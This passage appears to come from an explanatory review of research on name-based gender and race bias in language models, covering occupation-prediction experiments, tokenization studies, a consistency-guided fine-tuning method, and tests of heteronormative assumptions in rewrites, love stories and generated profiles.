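To check the method, An and colleagues put all 470 names into the same 240 Wikipedia sentences and averaged each name's embeddings. They then used logistic regression to predict from the averages whether most people with the name are female. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, using the whole embedding, the gender score alone, or a score along a random direction.

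| Model | Whole embedding | Gender score | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5 | 75.2 | 47.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0 | 67.8 | 55.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6 | 80.6 | 56.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7 | 70.6 | 55.6 |

For every model except Mistral-7B, the single score did about as well as the whole embedding or better. This can happen because a classifier that uses thousands of numbers per name, but has only about 330 names to learn from, can pick up chance patterns far more easily than one that uses a single number.

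An accuracy of 75% is far below the 99.9% for White names in 2024, but the new list includes many names given to both boys and girls. A breakdown in An's dissertation shows that a fifth of the Asian names are between 25% and 75% female, compared with about a tenth of the Black and White names and none of the Hispanic ones. To test whether models infer gender less accurately from Asian names, researchers would therefore still need to compare names from different racial groups that are equally female in the records.

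They also found that the text around a name changes its score. Describing someone as a nurse in the prompt made the name's representation more feminine, and typically male jobs had the opposite effect. Names used for both genders shifted more than strongly gendered ones. If Llama2-7B works similarly, it may have treated a name like Hanh as a woman's in one film dialogue and as a man's in another, depending on what the character said.

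### From names to occupations

The main experiment tested whether a name changes a model's guess about someone's job. An and colleagues used online biographies without names or pronouns, 135 of women and 135 of men for each of 28 occupations. They inserted each of the 470 names into every biography and asked the model for the person's occupation. This took 3,553,200 prompts per model, and well over 12 million in all.

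For each name, they measured how often the model correctly identified people in a given occupation, such as pastors. They then correlated this accuracy with the percentage of people with the name who are female. With Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was -0.55 for pastors, who are mostly men in the dataset, and 0.68 for dietitians, who are mostly women. The model tended to recognize fewer pastors and more dietitians as names became more feminine.

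One example biography describes an author of Christian devotional books for sports fans. Llama-3.1-8B labeled the author a "pastor" when the name was Luis or Logan and a "journalist" when it was Alejandra or Margarete. In another example, it labeled a nutrition coach a dietitian when the name was Bonnie and a personal trainer when it was Duc. That biography also mentions pregnancy and "becoming a new mom", so a man's name doesn't fit the text, much as two men's names wouldn't fit some lines written for a man and a woman.

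These correlations measure how consistently accuracy changes with a name's gender, not how large the change is. A correlation of 0.68 could come from a large accuracy gap between men's and women's names or from a small but consistent one.

An and colleagues then tested whether the gender score could explain the bias. For each occupation, they calculated the rank correlation between the names' gender scores and the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Across all 28 occupations, the rank correlation between this internal measure and the bias in the model's answers was 0.61 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 for Mistral-7B, so occupations with a stronger internal link to gender tended to show more bias.

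The 2024 study had not connected the strength of a name's gender signal to the model's answers, which left a gap in its explanation. The 2025 results make such a connection more plausible, though for a different task and different models. These results are only correlations. The gender score and the model's answer both depend on the name, so they could move together even if the model did not use the score. A stronger test would change only the score inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

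The score, which is based on the model's internal representations, is also an unreliable warning sign. It missed the bias in the model's answers for "nurse" and "journalist", and it indicated a bias for "physician" and "accountant" where the answers showed none. An and colleagues therefore present the score as a partial explanation and say that reliable detection remains difficult.

### Race and tokenization in later tests

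Two papers from autumn 2026 are relevant to other possible explanations for the 2024 results. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) studied which first names 12 modern tokenizers (the parts of language models that split text) keep whole. Among 7,469 fairly common names with clear demographic associations, 47.2% of White names, 46.4% of Asian and Pacific Islander names and 17.6% of Black names stayed whole in at least one tokenizer. So did 49.8% of men's names and 25.7% of women's names.

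This makes it less likely that splitting caused the lower scores for Asian names in 2024. If it had, it should have lowered the scores for Black names most, yet pairs of Black names scored about as high as pairs of White names. This is not conclusive, because the 2024 study used its own small list of names and older models.

Tokenization still seems to matter in newer models. Nayeem and Rafiei compared names that the tokenizer keeps whole with names that it splits, matching them by race, gender, frequency and length. They found that whole names tended to make words such as "excellent" more likely inside the model when it assessed a fellowship applicant. They could not match how often the names occurred in the training text, so they do not claim that splitting is the cause.

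In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked small open models which of two names better fitted a sentence, such as one about a person celebrating a 45th birthday. The number of pieces a model split a name into had no noticeable effect, but the names came from the 500 most popular for each gender in the 1980s and 2010s, so they probably varied little in this respect. Of gender, age, popularity and race, gender influenced the choice most and race least. This resembles the 2024 pattern, in which gender pairings mattered but interracial pairings as such did not. Models also chose women's names more often for a sentence about someone who had recently fought with a spouse than for the average sentence. That fits the suggestion from 2024 that models associate women's names with relationships, although Bhetwal and colleagues acknowledge that a forced choice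 between two names is an artificial test.

### Training a model to give the same answer

In the dissertation, An also proposes a way to reduce name bias, called consistency-guided fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a specific task. The method uses copies of the same biography with different names, and it rewards the model both for predicting the right occupation for each copy and for giving the same prediction for every copy.

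Both parts are necessary, because a model that called everyone a teacher would be perfectly consistent but useless. Similarly, a program that always answers "romantic" would pass any name-substitution test. Combining the two parts gave the best results, and one or two passes through the training data were enough.

The method reduced gender bias in occupation predictions more consistently than the other techniques An tried. It also raised overall accuracy slightly, while the others lowered it. It worked about equally well for names not in the fine-tuning data. This is a better result than in 2023, when An and Rudinger found that further training on balanced names barely helped, although that experiment used a different model and task.

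The fine-tuned model had mixed results on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two general tests of stereotyping. It scored slightly better on the measures of stereotyping, about level with one existing technique, but two other techniques did better on a score that also accounts for language ability. Its accuracy on general question answering stayed about the same.

An developed the method for occupations and did not apply it to relationships. Its benefits may not carry over without new training data. When An left some occupations out of the fine-tuning, the bias for those occupations usually fell much less than when they were included, though dietitians were a surprising exception. Training that does not reliably reduce bias for other jobs is unlikely to correct assumptions about couples. Fine-tuning on dialogues might correct them, but it would also teach the model to ignore base rates, which is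 an improvement only if counterfactual fairness is the right standard for this task.

In the dissertation's introduction, An refers to the "limited scope of observed disparities" in the relationship results but maintains that people should not neglect their social implications. "Limited scope" is a reasonable description of the racial results in particular, since they concern one group and a mostly Vietnamese list of names.

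### Couples in rewritten texts and stories

Other researchers have looked for heteronormative assumptions in newer commercial models, using writing tasks instead of asking how two speakers are related. In *ProText*, Kotek, Bowler and colleagues (2026) collected 640 short English texts from 100 writers. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, as they stood in April 2025, rewrite each text twice, in a journalistic style and in a more humorous one. They then checked whether the rewrites added or changed anyone's gender.

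Some rewrites turned couples into a man and a woman. One text described Eli Thompson cooking dinner for "the husband", and GPT-4o changed this to "her husband", making Eli a woman. When a writer said that Emma had broken up with them, Gemini called Emma "his partner". Another writer was looking forward to calling Kelsey "my wife", and Gemini had the writer joke that Kelsey would "make an honest man out of me".

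In the 2024 study, the names suggested two people of the same gender, and the model could avoid predicting a same-gender couple by choosing another type of relationship. Here the text already said that the two people were a couple, and the models supplied a gender that made the couple mixed-gender. The assumption that couples are mixed-gender could produce both errors.

The base-rate defense is weaker for rewriting than for predicting relationships. Most people who have a wife are men, so a model forced to guess the writer's gender would usually be right to guess "man". But the models weren't asked to guess, and they sometimes avoided doing so. GPT-4o wrote that another person with a future wife had announced "their engagement", and Gemini described a customer buying a gift for "their husband".

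Kotek and colleagues give examples of this mistake but don't report separately how often the models made it. This mistake and several other kinds of error, such as treating a singular "they" as plural, together made up 2.2% of the data. Many of the texts don't mention a partner, so the rate among those that do could be considerably higher.

Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, measured rates, but only for one model and one profession, by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, for a very short love story about a nurse. In four of the five conditions, the story also had to continue from a given opening. Three other AI models judged the 201 stories in each condition. The table shows their average scores, and a score of 1 would mean that every judge saw the feature in every story.

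| Opening | Male nurse | Female nurse | Different-sex couple | Same-sex couple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.017 | 0.726 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 0.023 | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.033 |
| The same, plus "her partner" | 0.007 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.007 |
| The same, plus "their partner" | 0.035 | 0.791 | 0.899 | 0.007 |
| The same, plus "his partner" | 0.867 | 0.116 | 0.683 | 0.199 |

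When the model was given no opening, none of its stories was about a same-sex couple. This is weak evidence that the model underrepresents such couples. They make up 1.4% of American married couples, and if the model wrote about them at that rate, a sample of 201 stories would still include none about 6% of the time.

The stories that began with "his partner" are more informative. About a fifth were about same-sex couples, far above the population share, so the model did not simply avoid such couples. Rios-Sialer concludes that the model associates male nurses with same-sex relationships. Another possibility is that it usually gives nurses a male love interest and kept doing so when the nurse was a man. Repeating the test with a profession that people associate with men would help distinguish between these explanations.

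In some of these stories, the nurse is a woman despite the word "his". In one, a man named Marcus marries Sarah and reheats dinner for her after her shifts, which makes Sarah the nurse. This resembles the Eli Thompson rewrite, but the stereotype that nurses are women could explain it without any assumption about couples.

### When a model has to state an orientation

A study of generated profiles seems to point the other way. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, had four models invent profiles of people, including their politics, religion, occupation and sexual orientation. In prompts where only a name hinted at the person's gender, GPT-4o mini made 7% of 500 people with men's names heterosexual, and 10.6% of 500 people with women's names. Most of the other men were gay, and all of the other women were bisexual. The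 other three models also greatly overrepresented sexual minorities.

Wang and colleagues suggest that online text mentions minority orientations more often than heterosexuality, and that raters may have favored diverse answers during training. The first explanation is consistent with the tests of couples. People seldom write that someone is heterosexual, so a model asked to name an orientation may pick one that writers mention more often. When it isn't asked about orientation, it can still default to a man and a woman.

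The profiles also seem to reflect a stock character more than associations with particular names. GPT-4o mini made 99.8% of the people with men's names liberal and nearly half of them graphic designers. The results also changed a lot with the prompt. When it described the person as a Baby Boomer instead of giving a name, 98% of the profiles were heterosexual. A model's answer to a direct question about orientation is therefore a poor guide to how it will interpret a couple in a story or a conversation.
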